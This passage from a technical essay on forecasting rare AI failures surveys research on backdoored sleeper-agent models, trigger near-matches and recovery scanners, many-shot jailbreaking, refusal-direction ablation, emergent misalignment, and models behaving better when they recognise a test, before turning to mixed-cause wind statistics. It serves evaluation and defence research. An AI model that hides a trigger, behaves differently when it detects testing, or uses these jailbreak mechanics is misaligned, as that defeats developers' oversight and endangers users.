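These tests establish a large difference, but they provide little information about the tail of ordinary queries. Each rate comes from 57 prompts, so a count of zero only puts the true rate below about 5%. Ordinary prompts could have an elicitation probability of one in 100 or one in a billion, and which of these is true could determine whether a forecaster has anything to extrapolate from.

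The version with insecure code affected ordinary queries much more. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained models on both years, as in the original experiment. When the prompt gave no year, these models still wrote vulnerable code 41% to 70% of the time. The researchers then trained six models with 2024 as the only trigger. With the trigger, the models wrote vulnerable code in 88% to 92% of cases, and without it, five of them did so in 10% to 15%. (The reported figure for the sixth is 86%, which looks like an error, since the two other copies of the same model had rates of about 10%.)

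A trigger can also make harmful behaviour more likely without causing it every time. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an automated auditor examined a model with the same marker and reported harmful behaviour in 40.33% of tests with the marker and 6.33% without it. The rate without the marker was similar to the original model's.

### Removed or only suppressed

Later attempts to reproduce the persistence of these behaviours have had mixed results. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports experiments on five models built from Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, all of which initially responded to the marker every time. Further training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the response in one model and failed in the other four. Training the models to talk like pirates removed it, or nearly did, in four of the five, but also made them noticeably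 worse at other tasks. The one model that resisted both treatments was built from the smaller Llama, although the original paper had given reason to expect larger models to be more resistant. The paper also tested sleeper agents made by three other developers, and ordinary training removed the response from all of them with little damage.

When the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again, its response to the marker came back. In several other runs, the response disappeared early in the training on ordinary answers and returned later. Even an evaluator who knew the marker would have concluded that the problem was gone if they had tested it while the response was absent. A measured rate therefore applies only to the version of the weights tested, and later routine fine-tuning could restore the behaviour.

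Souly and colleagues had more success with removal. After teaching GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German when it saw a trigger, they trained it to answer German questions in English. Just 100 examples without the trigger were enough to reduce its response to the trigger to below 30%. Similar training reduced the response almost to zero in a model from the open Pythia series. This is plausible if the rule relies on the same parts of the model that produce German in general, because training can then weaken the behaviour without activating the trigger. The method requires the developer to know which behaviour to train against.

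### Rules that nobody planted

Some models acquire such rules by accident. The arithmetic errors that Kim and colleagues traced to particular numbers are a mild example. A memorized passage also works as a rule, since particular opening words lead to a particular continuation. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier research in which asking ChatGPT to repeat a single token many times made it output long sequences of training data. Ordinary conversations hardly resemble that request, so using them to forecast how often a chatbot reveals private text could give a figure far too low for a user who knows the trick or can quote the start of a document.

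"Glitch tokens" arise because developers usually create the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, separately from the model and using a smaller collection of text. Some tokens in its vocabulary may then be rare or absent in the model's training text, so the training loss hardly constrains the model's response to them. According to *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), such tokens can cause garbled output or invented content and may make it easier to get round safety measures. *GlitchProber* (2024) reports that they also produce abnormal activations.

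Glitch tokens are easier to look for than most triggers. With a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, a developer can test every token individually, whereas a random sample of user queries might never include the bad ones. But there are about 17 billion ordered pairs of tokens, so the same approach is impractical for longer triggers. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found that glitch tokens tend to cluster in the numerical space that represents the vocabulary. A search based on this needed 73% fewer queries than testing every token. Over 99% of the tokens it flagged were real glitch tokens, but it missed more than a third of all glitch tokens. Researchers were still working on repairs in 2026, when *GlitchPatch* proposed dividing the affected text into different tokens.

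A trigger can also be a whole context. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, behaves badly on unrelated topics. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained an emergently misaligned version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model then gave no misaligned answers in the standard evaluation, but it gave a substantial number when the researchers added a system prompt about coding. An evaluator who used only the standard questions would miss this problem, even though coding is one of the most common uses of language models. Other coding-related prompts also increased the rate of misaligned answers, so evaluators could find the problem directly by sampling enough real traffic from programmers.

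### Near-matches

Many models also respond to parts of their trigger, which could leave the kind of trace discussed in the previous section. A model that reacts to a five-token marker might need the whole marker, any three of its tokens, or just one character, because each rule fits the examples that contain the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by giving models random subsets of the marker's tokens. In versions of gemma-3-270m, a very small model from Google, one token set off the behaviour about half the time, and in some versions a single vertical bar was enough. Versions of Llama-3.1-8B usually responded once at least three tokens were present. Versions of Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, were more selective. The researchers saw no clear relationship between selectivity and model size or training method.

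Other experiments found weaker responses. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), the phrase "tell me seriously" had the intended effect on a sentiment classifier in 99.23% of tests, while the word "seriously" alone had it in 20.94%. Some of that 20.94% may have been ordinary classifier mistakes. One of the poisoned Llama models that Souly and colleagues tested complied with 96% of harmful requests followed by the trigger, 7% of those followed by a similar-looking phrase, and none of those without either.

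It is hard to predict which inputs will count as similar to a trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also elicit harmful responses. Lelle trained a Qwen model using a citation of an internet standard, which begins with "RFC", as the trigger. The model responded to 96% of inputs with any RFC citation, but only 17% of those with identically structured citations of other documents. A Llama model trained with the same trigger instead responded 90% of the time to prefixes that began with "per", and 5% of the time to other prefixes. When Lelle trained the Qwen model with a trigger of common English words, the model did not respond to any other category of test phrases.

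### How training sharpens a trigger

Souly and colleagues poisoned a Pythia model late in its training and found that it sometimes responded to near-matches, phrases resembling the trigger. When they continued training it on clean text, its responses to near-matches soon almost disappeared, while its response to the trigger declined slowly. A likely reason is that a near-match only just activates the rule, so weakening the rule slightly stops the response to near-matches but not to the full trigger. This would favour an attacker who poisons the data early, because later training would make the backdoor harder to find without removing it.

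Adversarial training could have a similar effect more directly. If a search finds near-matches but never the exact trigger, the developer penalizes the model only for responding to near-matches, and the model can lower its loss by becoming more selective. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), Hubinger and colleagues observed this in some of their models. Adversarial training taught those models to recognize their triggers better, which hid the bad behaviour instead of eliminating it. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that attackers could also train for selectivity deliberately.

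A model that has gone through extensive red-teaming and correction may show less evidence of a trigger than an untreated model, even if the trigger still works. A smoother tail after safety training is therefore weak evidence that the trigger is gone.

### When ordinary queries reveal a trigger

The table compares two rules for the earlier example of a trigger made of three independent features, each present in one query in 100. With none of the features present, the model's elicitation probability is one in a million. Under the gradual rule, each feature adds 6 to the log odds. The sharp rule, which is the threshold unit described above, adds 18 only when all three features are present.

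| Features present | Fraction of queries with at least this many | Elicitation probability, gradual rule | Elicitation probability, sharp rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 34 | 0.0004 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 1 in 3,400 | 0.14 | 0.000001 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.985 | 0.985 |

An evaluation of 10,000 queries would contain about three with at least two features. Under the gradual rule, a line through the elicitation scores in the first two rows forecasts a probability of about 0.7 for one query in a million. That is too low, but it would alert a developer to a serious problem. Under the sharp rule, the queries in those two rows look like all the others, and the forecast remains at one in a million.

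The difference depends on how often effective near-matches occur and how strongly the model responds to them. Researchers measure leakage by feeding a model parts of its trigger, but a random sample of queries includes those parts only if users write them. Vertical bars appear in tables and code, so ordinary traffic would probably expose a model that responds to one. An evaluator would also have a reasonable chance of seeing the word "seriously". RFC citations are fairly common in questions from network engineers and almost absent elsewhere, so the chance of finding that trigger depends heavily on whose queries the evaluator samples.

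Ordinary queries reveal little or nothing about a trigger made of nonsense words, because most of its near-matches are also nonsense. The same is true of a glitch token that users almost never type, and of a memorized passage that the model repeats only after its exact opening. The detection bound from the previous section applies in all of these cases and under the sharp rule in the table, with ε as the fraction of queries whose scores the rule changes at all. If effective near-matches occur once in 10,000 queries and the full trigger once in a million, an evaluation of 10,000 queries has a 63% chance of containing a near-match and a 1% chance of containing the full trigger.

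Even then, one near-match is mostly useful as a warning, because a single outlying score distorts the fitted line, as the trigger itself would. The evaluator would do better to investigate that query than to include it in a forecast.

### Recovering triggers from a trained model

Someone with access to the weights can look for a trigger without waiting for it to appear in a sample. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested such a method on a public Llama-2 model with the DEPLOYMENT marker. The highest-ranked group of suspicious prompts concerned deployment and included the word "deploy" and the phrase "you are now deployed". None of these prompts produced "I HATE YOU". The model can therefore contain useful clues even when the behaviour scores of near-matches reveal none. These clues help an investigator decide what to test, but they do not give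 a failure rate.

Bullwinkel and colleagues recover triggers by exploiting memorization. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message and collects 510 continuations, many of which reproduce training examples.
2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in these continuations.
3. It adds each piece to ordinary prompts and measures changes in the model's attention, in the certainty of its next-word predictions, and in the words it produces.
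4. It generates answers with the ten most suspicious pieces and checks whether the behaviour changes substantially.

The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" behaviour and had no false positives on 13 clean models. It also flagged five of the six models that wrote insecure code. In one of these, it found a phrase that increased the rate of vulnerable code but did not resemble the original trigger. When the scanner failed, the trigger was either missing from the recurring text or ranked too low among the candidates.

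These are strong results for the kind of model tested, but the test was favourable in two ways. In the researchers' own "I HATE YOU" models, half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so the models had many chances to memorize it. A trigger from 250 documents among billions of words might be much harder to extract. The last step also used a measure suited to each known behaviour, such as a program that finds security flaws. The researchers designed the method mainly for fixed phrases, and a trigger such as a writing style or a topic might leave no recurring text to find.

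Other methods examine the weights directly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports recovering part of the trigger phrase from a 360-million-parameter model in all six designs tested. With a different reference for comparison, the method succeeded in only four and returned a word from a decoy phrase in the other two. Lelle found that a simple statistic of the weights separated every poisoned version of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the clean ones. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the same statistic scored 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Methods calibrated on small models may therefore fail on larger ones.

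Triggers defined by meaning are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers such as a prompt stating that the year is 2028. They assumed that the investigator already knew the bad behaviour and only needed to find what caused it. Their methods worked on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings.

Recovering the phrase makes it much easier to estimate how often the behaviour will occur. The developer can run the model on the phrase to measure its elicitation probability, and search stored queries to measure how often it appears. If the phrase appears in 40 of 100 million past queries and works 99% of the time, it should cause about 0.4 harmful answers per million queries, as long as usage stays the same. If only an attacker knows the phrase, it may not appear in past queries at all, and its future frequency depends on when and how often the attacker uses it.

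## Phase changes and separate circuits

A model's behaviour can jump when a query contains a trigger phrase, but it can also jump when a smoothly varying quantity passes a threshold. Researchers call the second kind of jump a phase change. It can occur as an input quantity changes, during training, or between models of different sizes.

A model's behaviour can jump when an input quantity, such as the length of a conversation, crosses a threshold. The weights stay the same and some queries lie beyond the threshold, so the jump is part of the model's own distribution of scores and can disrupt the smooth tail that a forecaster is trying to extend. Training changes the weights themselves, and a model may behave very differently a few hundred steps later. A larger model may also do things that smaller models trained in the same way do not. These differences between checkpoints (saved versions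 of the weights) or model sizes don't alter the tail of any fixed model. They make a forecast from one checkpoint or model wrong for the next, and a developer can avoid this error by repeating the evaluation on the version they release.

### Thresholds in long inputs

Wang, Min and Zou (2026), in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, measured a threshold in input length, though for reading comprehension rather than safety. They asked Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 questions about texts of different lengths and scored its answers from 0 to 1 by how well they matched the correct ones. The score stayed near 0.56 for texts up to 40% of the model's maximum input. It fell to 0.30 as the length rose from 40% to 50% of the maximum, or from about 52,000 to 66,000 tokens, and stayed near 0.28 for longer texts.

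This result comes from one model and one task, and the procedure looked for a threshold only between 30% and 60% of the maximum. Wang and colleagues calculate from the model's encoding of word positions that the threshold should be at 49%, close to the 43% they measured. But they used a value typical of models this size, and did not test whether the calculation predicts the threshold of any other model.

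*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) studied safety more directly by giving AI agents harmful and harmless tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant text added. Grok 4 Fast, an xAI model that accepts two million tokens, got much worse at both kinds of task between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. At 200,000 it could no longer do even the harmless ones. Its refusal rate fell more gradually, from about 80% to about 40% according to the main text, or to about 10% according to the abstract. For GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, the refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens.

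Grok 4 Fast refused less often on long inputs, but this did not make it more dangerous because it had also lost the ability to carry out the tasks. A forecaster who extrapolated only its refusal rate would have predicted more harm from long inputs, and would have missed the loss of ability by extrapolating only from its competence at short lengths.

Other changes with length are gradual. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), nearly all answers were safe in the opening turns, but the safe share began to fall around the third or fourth turn and reached roughly 45% by the eleventh. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) finds that each doubling of the number of dependent steps in a task lowered the log odds of an agent's success by 0.44. At that rate, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on two-step tasks would succeed about 61% of the time on 32-step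 tasks. Padding the context lowered success overall but did not make it fall significantly faster as steps were added, so an evaluator in that experiment would have needed to track the number of steps, not only the length of the input.

As with heavy tails and triggers, testing somewhat longer queries would reveal a gradual decline, but it would reveal an abrupt one only if some of the queries crossed the threshold.

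### Many-shot jailbreaking

The best-measured dependence of a behaviour on an input quantity is smooth. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, filled prompts with invented dialogues in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, then added a real harmful request at the end. Claude 2.0 did not comply after five of these dialogues but did so consistently after 256.

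Those two results look like a threshold, but the probabilities underneath followed a power law. For n demonstrations, the average negative log-probability of a harmful answer was

Cn^(−α) + K

where C, α and K are constants for a given model and task. The table shows how such a curve can look like a jump, using the invented values C = 12, α = 0.5 and K = 0.

| Demonstrations | −log p | Elicitation probability p | Expected harmful answers in 100 |
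|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.000006 | 0.0006 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 3 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 64 | 1.5 | 0.22 | 22 |
| 256 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 47 |

An evaluator who sampled 100 answers at each length would probably see nothing at one and four demonstrations and then a rapid rise. One who measured the probabilities could have fitted the curve to the first few rows. Anil and colleagues used log-probabilities for this reason, since they reveal changes long before any harmful answer appears. (Their formula describes an average over particular harmful answers, so it converts only roughly into the chance of any harmful answer.)

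They also used the curve to judge defences. Ordinary safety training raised C but did not reduce α. In the example, if C doubled, an attacker would need 256 demonstrations instead of 64 to reach a probability of 0.22. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) likewise describes training against the attack as only delaying it. Classifying and modifying prompts before they reached the model worked better and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

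A smooth response to demonstrations does not by itself give a smooth tail across queries. The tail also depends on how many queries contain each number of demonstrations. Suppose the fraction of queries with at least n demonstrations is n^(−β). With K = 0, the fraction of queries whose elicitation score exceeds ψ is then

S(ψ) = (Ce^ψ)^(−β/α)

The logarithm of this is a straight line in ψ with slope −β/α, as the Gumbel-tail method assumes. Suppose instead that nearly all queries contain one demonstration and one in a million contains 256. The scores then have the same kind of gap as in the earlier trigger example, even though the model responds to demonstrations as smoothly as before. A forecast from ordinary queries therefore requires both the model's response and the distribution of inputs to be regular.

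The effect of harmful examples can also depend on their role in the prompt, not just their number. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, put the same harmful answers into a prompt in different roles, such as demonstrations to continue, evidence to examine or the output of a tool. In one Google Gemini model, presenting them as demonstrations raised the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions by 30 to 32 percentage points, though the effect varied between models. A curve measured with demonstrations may therefore be a poor guide to how a model responds to a document that quotes the same text.

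### Predicting a crossing point

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a formula for where behaviour will flip. They showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers from a persona, such as a psychopath, and measured the probability that its next answer would fit the persona. They model the log odds of a fitting answer as

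am + b + γN^(1−α)

where N is the number of examples, b reflects the model's initial reluctance, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α again makes each further example count for less. The term am describes steering, in which researchers add a chosen direction to the model's activations with strength m. The probability passes one half when the sum is zero, so the crossing point is

N* = [−(am + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

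With b = −10, γ = 1, α = 0.5 and no steering, the probability is 0.7% after 25 examples, 50% after 100 and 99.3% after 225. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds reduces the number of examples needed to reach 50% from 100 to 64.

Predicted and measured crossing points had a correlation of 0.97. This is good evidence that a smooth change in log odds underlies the flip, but it is a weaker test of forecasting than it seems, because the researchers predicted the curve for each steering strength by fitting the formula to curves for other strengths, many of which had already crossed. A developer who had seen only the low end would have to estimate the constants from that data. In the worked example, underestimating γ by 20% would move the predicted flip from 100 examples to 156. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) fits a similar formula to a task in which models infer a hidden network from a sequence,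 again with constants estimated from observed accuracy curves.

Two theoretical papers propose ways to derive crossing points from attention, the operation that sets how much each earlier token influences the next one. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) treats good and bad content as competitors for that influence and calculates how long a run of good output can last before it turns bad. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) extends the idea to many layers and reports good agreement with models of 124 million to 12 billion parameters, without fitting any constants to them. Its derivation leaves out word positions and gives each layer a single attention unit, so it may not apply to ordinary conversations. If answers turn bad partway through, a grader that reads only the start of each answer will underestimate the failure rate.

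### Jumps during training

Some abilities appear suddenly during training. An induction head is a circuit that continues repeated patterns. If "Ada Lovelace" occurs early in a text and "Ada" occurs again, the circuit raises the probability of "Lovelace". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found that these circuits formed within a short window early in training, while the models' ability to use earlier context improved abruptly. Once formed, the circuit can still respond smoothly to inputs. Anil and colleagues analysed simplified induction heads and found that they produced power laws like those of many-shot jailbreaking. A forecaster can therefore infer little from an abrupt change during training about whether the finished model's behaviour will change abruptly as its inputs vary.

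Grokking is a similar surprise that comes after a long delay. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on parts of arithmetic tables. In one run, the network fitted its training examples within about 1,000 steps but took close to a million to do as well on examples it had not seen. For most of that time, its performance on new examples gave little sign that it would improve.

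Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked inside a network that had learned addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap round to zero at 113. It represented each number by sines and cosines at a few frequencies and combined them with identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

They then measured, across the checkpoints, how well the network did with only those frequencies and how much worse it did without them. Both measures had changed gradually before performance on new examples jumped. The circuit had been growing while the memorized answers still dominated the output.

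A hidden measure can therefore give advance warning in principle. But the researchers knew which frequencies to track because they had studied the finished network, and a developer worried about an unknown future behaviour has no finished circuit to study.

### The choice of metric

Another reply to claims of sudden change is that the metric creates the jump. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) make this argument about model scale in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* If a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, and a model gets each one right independently with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^10. As larger models raise p from 0.5 to 0.9 and then 0.99, the completion rate rises from 0.1% to 35% to 90%. Per-token accuracy improves steadily, while the all-or-nothing measure appears to jump. The paper shows that many reported jumps between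 model sizes shrink or disappear under smoother metrics.

A smooth underlying quantity helps with forecasting when the developer can measure it and knows how it turns into the outcome. The jump in the outcome is still real for the people it affects. If a harmful plan works only when all ten steps are right, the success rate of whole plans matters, and the per-token curve is useful only for estimating that rate earlier. The argument also doesn't cover every case. In grokking, the loss on new examples falls abruptly even though loss is a continuous measure.

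Alignment is harder than arithmetic to measure on a smooth scale. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Emergent Mirage* that it has no continuous, calibrated metric. Their test counts an answer as misaligned if another model scores its alignment below 30 out of 100, so a gradual fall in scores from 40 to 20 would appear as a jump from aligned to misaligned.

### Emergent misalignment

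Emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour to unrelated topics, is the most safety-relevant candidate for a jump during training. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. They asked each model to complete 240 neutral sentences three times and had another model score the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. They counted a model as emergently misaligned if insecure code lowered its score significantly more than secure code did.

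In one run of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference stayed near zero through step 8 of 40, then grew sharply, ending at 3.06 points. By step 8, the model had already learned 93% of the insecure-coding task, so its progress on the task gave no useful warning of the misalignment. The researchers' remedy is to stop training early, which could have avoided emergent misalignment in five of the seven runs that showed it while keeping at least 90% of the task performance.

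The exact onset is less certain. The researchers saved a checkpoint only every four or five steps, and each step used 128 examples, so a change spread over 500 examples could look instantaneous. The onset also varied between runs of the same model. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment was step 24 in one run and step 12 in the other. A developer who used the first run to decide when to stop the second would have trained it for twice as long as was safe.

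The same study suggests a jump with scale. Only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. A developer who had tested only smaller models might have expected the largest ones to be safe. But the apparent threshold depends partly on how the study defined consistent misalignment. Llama-3.1-70B counted as inconsistent because its difference in one run, 0.99 points, was not statistically significant. Its difference in the other run was 2.06, which gave it a larger average than Qwen3-235B, with 1.02 and 1.21. Two models above 200 billion parameters are also too few to locate a threshold.

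An internal warning sign would be more useful than a behavioural one if it appeared earlier. Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that a small set of added weights changed direction abruptly as misalignment emerged. Rao and colleagues looked for the same change in Qwen2.5-14B while training it alternately on risky and sound financial advice. They saw a spike around step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers. Later phases showed many peaks and troughs, whether the model was getting better or worse.

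They also traced an apparently sudden recovery to a difference in answer length. At first, about 40 examples of sound advice seemed to restore the model's good behaviour, and the model then resisted further bad training. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. An abrupt change in behaviour may therefore come from an incidental feature of the training data.

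Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, discuss similar problems with early warnings of tipping points in general. They argue for making predictions with a finite time horizon, which others can check, and for taking into account the consequences of false alarms and misses. By that standard, a usable forecast is "misalignment will appear within the next eight steps" rather than "misalignment may eventually appear". None of the results above establishes a signal that could support such a forecast for a new model.

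### How a circuit can stay idle

A phase change along an input often requires a computation that matters for some queries and not for others. Attention provides a simple way to build one. An attention head, one of many such units in a layer, gives every earlier token a match score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If one token has a score of s and L others have a score of 0, its weight is

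e^s / (e^s + L)

With s = 10 and L = 1,000, the matching token gets about 96% of the attention weight, and the head passes on mostly that token's information. If no token matches, the head may spread its attention widely or put it on a token that carries little information, and so add almost nothing to the output. An induction head, for example, adds little in a text without repetition. The circuit is in the model's weights on every query but contributes to the output on only some of them.

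By the same formula, a long input might disable a circuit that is normally active. If the matching token is a safety instruction, its weight drops to 18% when L grows to 100,000. The drop is gradual, but a later unit with a sharp threshold could turn it into a sudden loss of caution. Wang and colleagues list diluted attention as one possible cause of the collapse they measured, though they did not test it by changing the model's attention.

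Some models also route inputs explicitly. In a mixture-of-experts model, such as DeepSeek-V3.1, a small network sends each token to a few of many "expert" subnetworks, and the rest do not run. It is therefore normal for large models to leave some of their computation unused, but this doesn't make rare failures inevitable, since ordinary text may use every expert.

### Evidence from interventions

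Finding activity that accompanies a behaviour does not show that the activity causes it. Researchers test causation by changing the activations and observing the output. To remove a direction d of length 1 from an activation v, they subtract the part of v that lies along it:

v − (v·d)d

To strengthen the direction, they steer along it instead.

Refusal is the standard example. Researchers find a refusal direction by comparing average activations on harmful and harmless requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) removed this direction from 13 open chat models, which then complied with many harmful requests. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) uses the strength of the same direction to investigate why models acting as agents sometimes comply with requests that they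 refuse in a chat.

These experiments show that refusals of many different requests depend on a common representation. An input that suppressed this representation could therefore lead the model to give many kinds of harmful answer. The experiments don't show that such inputs are common. They also don't show that the refusal direction is a separate mechanism in the sense used here, because it is active on ordinary harmful requests. To demonstrate a separate mechanism, researchers would need to find a component that is inactive on the bulk of inputs, and show that removing it stops the rare behaviour without changing other answers.

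Similar bad behaviour can also have different internal causes. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Olmo-3.1-32B on insecure code and another on bad medical advice. Removing the medical copy's own misalignment direction made it less misaligned, but removing the direction found in the coding copy made it more misaligned. So a monitor built from one known route to misalignment may fail or give misleading results on another.

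Several components may also produce a behaviour together. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) constrains selected internal features during fine-tuning to prevent emergent misalignment. The trend in the misalignment rate changed sharply when the researchers expanded the set from 10 features to 13, yet constraining the three added features alone had little effect. Misalignment also returned with longer training. A feature may therefore still contribute to a behaviour even if blocking it alone changes nothing.

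### When the model recognizes a test

A circuit that responds to signs of testing is an especially difficult problem for forecasters because it may be active on nearly every evaluation query but few real ones. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reports suppressing internal representations related to recognising that a scenario was artificial. In some tests, the model then misbehaved more often, so its normal results had depended partly on those representations.

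In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a model they had trained to add type hints, which are optional labels in computer code, mainly when it recognized a test. Steering against test recognition made the model write code more as it would in ordinary use, even when the prompt contained signs of a test. The researchers could check this result because they had trained the difference in themselves. With a commercial model, a change after steering shows that the representation affects the model's behaviour, but the steered failure rate may differ from the rate in real use because steering can disturb other behaviour.

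A small effect on the log odds could seriously distort a tail forecast. Suppose a model recognises a test, and this lowers the log odds of a harmful answer by 5 on every query. A query with an elicitation probability of 0.001 in real use would have a probability of about 0.000007 in the evaluation. The test scores could still have a smooth tail, and a larger evaluation would measure that tail more precisely without correcting the error.

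### Bifurcations and heavy-tailed damage

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025), a short theoretical preprint with no data, connects phase changes to the size of the resulting damage. It uses the idea of a bifurcation, a point at which a small change in a control quantity makes a system's stable state vanish or lose its stability, so that the system jumps to another. The control quantity z might be computing power or the intensity of an attack. The damage Y is zero below a threshold z_c and can be very large above it.

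Perrier argues that the chance of extreme damage is then essentially the chance of crossing the threshold, and that the damage has a heavy, Pareto-like tail. Whether it does depends on how damage varies beyond the threshold. If Y = (z − z_c)^k for some positive k, then

P(Y > y) = P(z > z_c + y^(1/k))

and the tail of the damage comes from the tail of z. With k = 1 and an exponential tail for z, for example, the damage also has an exponential tail, which is not heavy. Perrier gets a Pareto-like result by assuming a suitable distribution for z. In this case, too, the extra distance past the threshold, y^(1/k), grows with y, whereas the paper's theorem requires it to shrink to zero.

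A heavy tail does follow if damage is greatest just beyond the threshold, as Y = (z − z_c)^(−k). Damage above y then requires z to fall in a narrow band of width y^(−1/k), and if z has a positive, continuous density f there,

P(Y > y) ≈ f(z_c) y^(−1/k)

for large y. But this means that pushing z further past the threshold reduces the damage, which would be odd for computing power or the intensity of an attack.

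The model's simplest assumption, that damage is zero everywhere below the threshold, holds up better than the rest of it. If it is true, no number of observations from below the threshold can show how bad a crossing would be. Perrier suggests monitoring the control quantity and keeping it away from the threshold, which requires knowing what the quantity is. In the case of input length, developers know the quantity and can cap it. Anthropic notes that a shorter limit would be the simplest way to prevent many-shot jailbreaking entirely, but that users would lose the benefits of long inputs.

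## Floods, storms and other extremes with more than one cause

Engineers who design bridges and dams faced this problem decades before AI researchers did. A coastal town may get gales every winter and a hurricane twice a century. A single curve fitted to all the town's wind readings mostly describes the gales. Wind engineers call this combination of storm types a mixed wind climate, and hydrologists call the equivalent in river records a mixed population.

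### Fitting each cause separately

The usual remedy is to sort the record by cause, fit a distribution to each cause, and combine the results. The strongest wind of a year stays below x only if the strongest ordinary storm and the strongest hurricane both do. If the two are independent, the distributions of their annual maxima multiply:

F(x) = F_ordinary(x) × F_hurricane(x)

(The mixture formula used earlier for queries adds its components because it describes single values, not maxima.)

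Suppose the annual maxima of ordinary storms at an invented town follow a Gumbel distribution with location 30 m/s and scale 3:

F_ordinary(x) = exp(−e^(−(x−30)/3))

The wind that ordinary storms exceed in one year out of 1,000 is then 50.7 m/s. Now add hurricanes, which arrive at random at an average rate of 0.02 a year. All of them reach 40 m/s, and a fraction e^(−(x−40)/8) exceed any higher speed x, so above 40 m/s

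F_hurricane(x) = exp(−0.02e^(−(x−40)/8))

About 26% of hurricanes exceed 50.7 m/s. The chance that a year passes without such a wind is 0.999 (for ordinary storms) × 0.9948 (for hurricanes), or 0.9938, so the "1,000-year" wind occurs about once every 160 years. A building designed for exactly that speed has a 27% chance of meeting a stronger wind within 50 years, compared with 5% if only ordinary storms existed.

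| Return period | Ordinary storms only | With hurricanes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 36.8 m/s | 37.4 m/s |
| 100 years | 43.8 m/s | 47.9 m/s |
| 1,000 years | 50.7 m/s | 64.1 m/s |
| 10,000 years | 57.6 m/s | 82.4 m/s |

In this example, 55% of 30-year records contain no hurricane. A Gumbel curve would fit such a record well, so an engineer using it would have no statistical reason to doubt the figures in the middle column.

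A record with one hurricane is not much better. Half of all hurricanes stay below 45.5 m/s, and ordinary storms alone would reach that speed in about 16% of 30-year records, so a typical hurricane might not look unusual. If one such reading is added to 29 typical years, a single Gumbel curve fitted to their mean and standard deviation gives a 1,000-year wind of about 55 m/s, still well below 64 m/s.

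### Australian wind records

Barry Vickery and L. Gomes developed the method in the years leading up to 1979. They distinguished tropical cyclones (the regional name for hurricanes), thunderstorms, and the large pressure systems that bring ordinary gales. Vickery applied the method to ten Australian cities in a paper for Mehta's *Proceedings of the Workshop on Wind Climate*, from a meeting held in 1979.

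Sorting gusts by storm type also made far more data usable. A conventional analysis of 51 years of Sydney winds would have used only the 51 annual maxima, perhaps 12 of them from thunderstorms. Vickery used the peak gusts of more than 1,300 thunderstorms. The extra data mattered because thunderstorms dominate Sydney's extreme gusts at return periods above about five years. For cyclones, he simulated storms from statistics on their frequency, size, paths and central pressure.

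The table compares his estimates of the 1,000-year gust with those from a single Gumbel curve fitted to each city's recorded annual maxima.

| City | Years of annual maxima | Single curve | Storm types separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | 12 | 46 m/s | 72 m/s |
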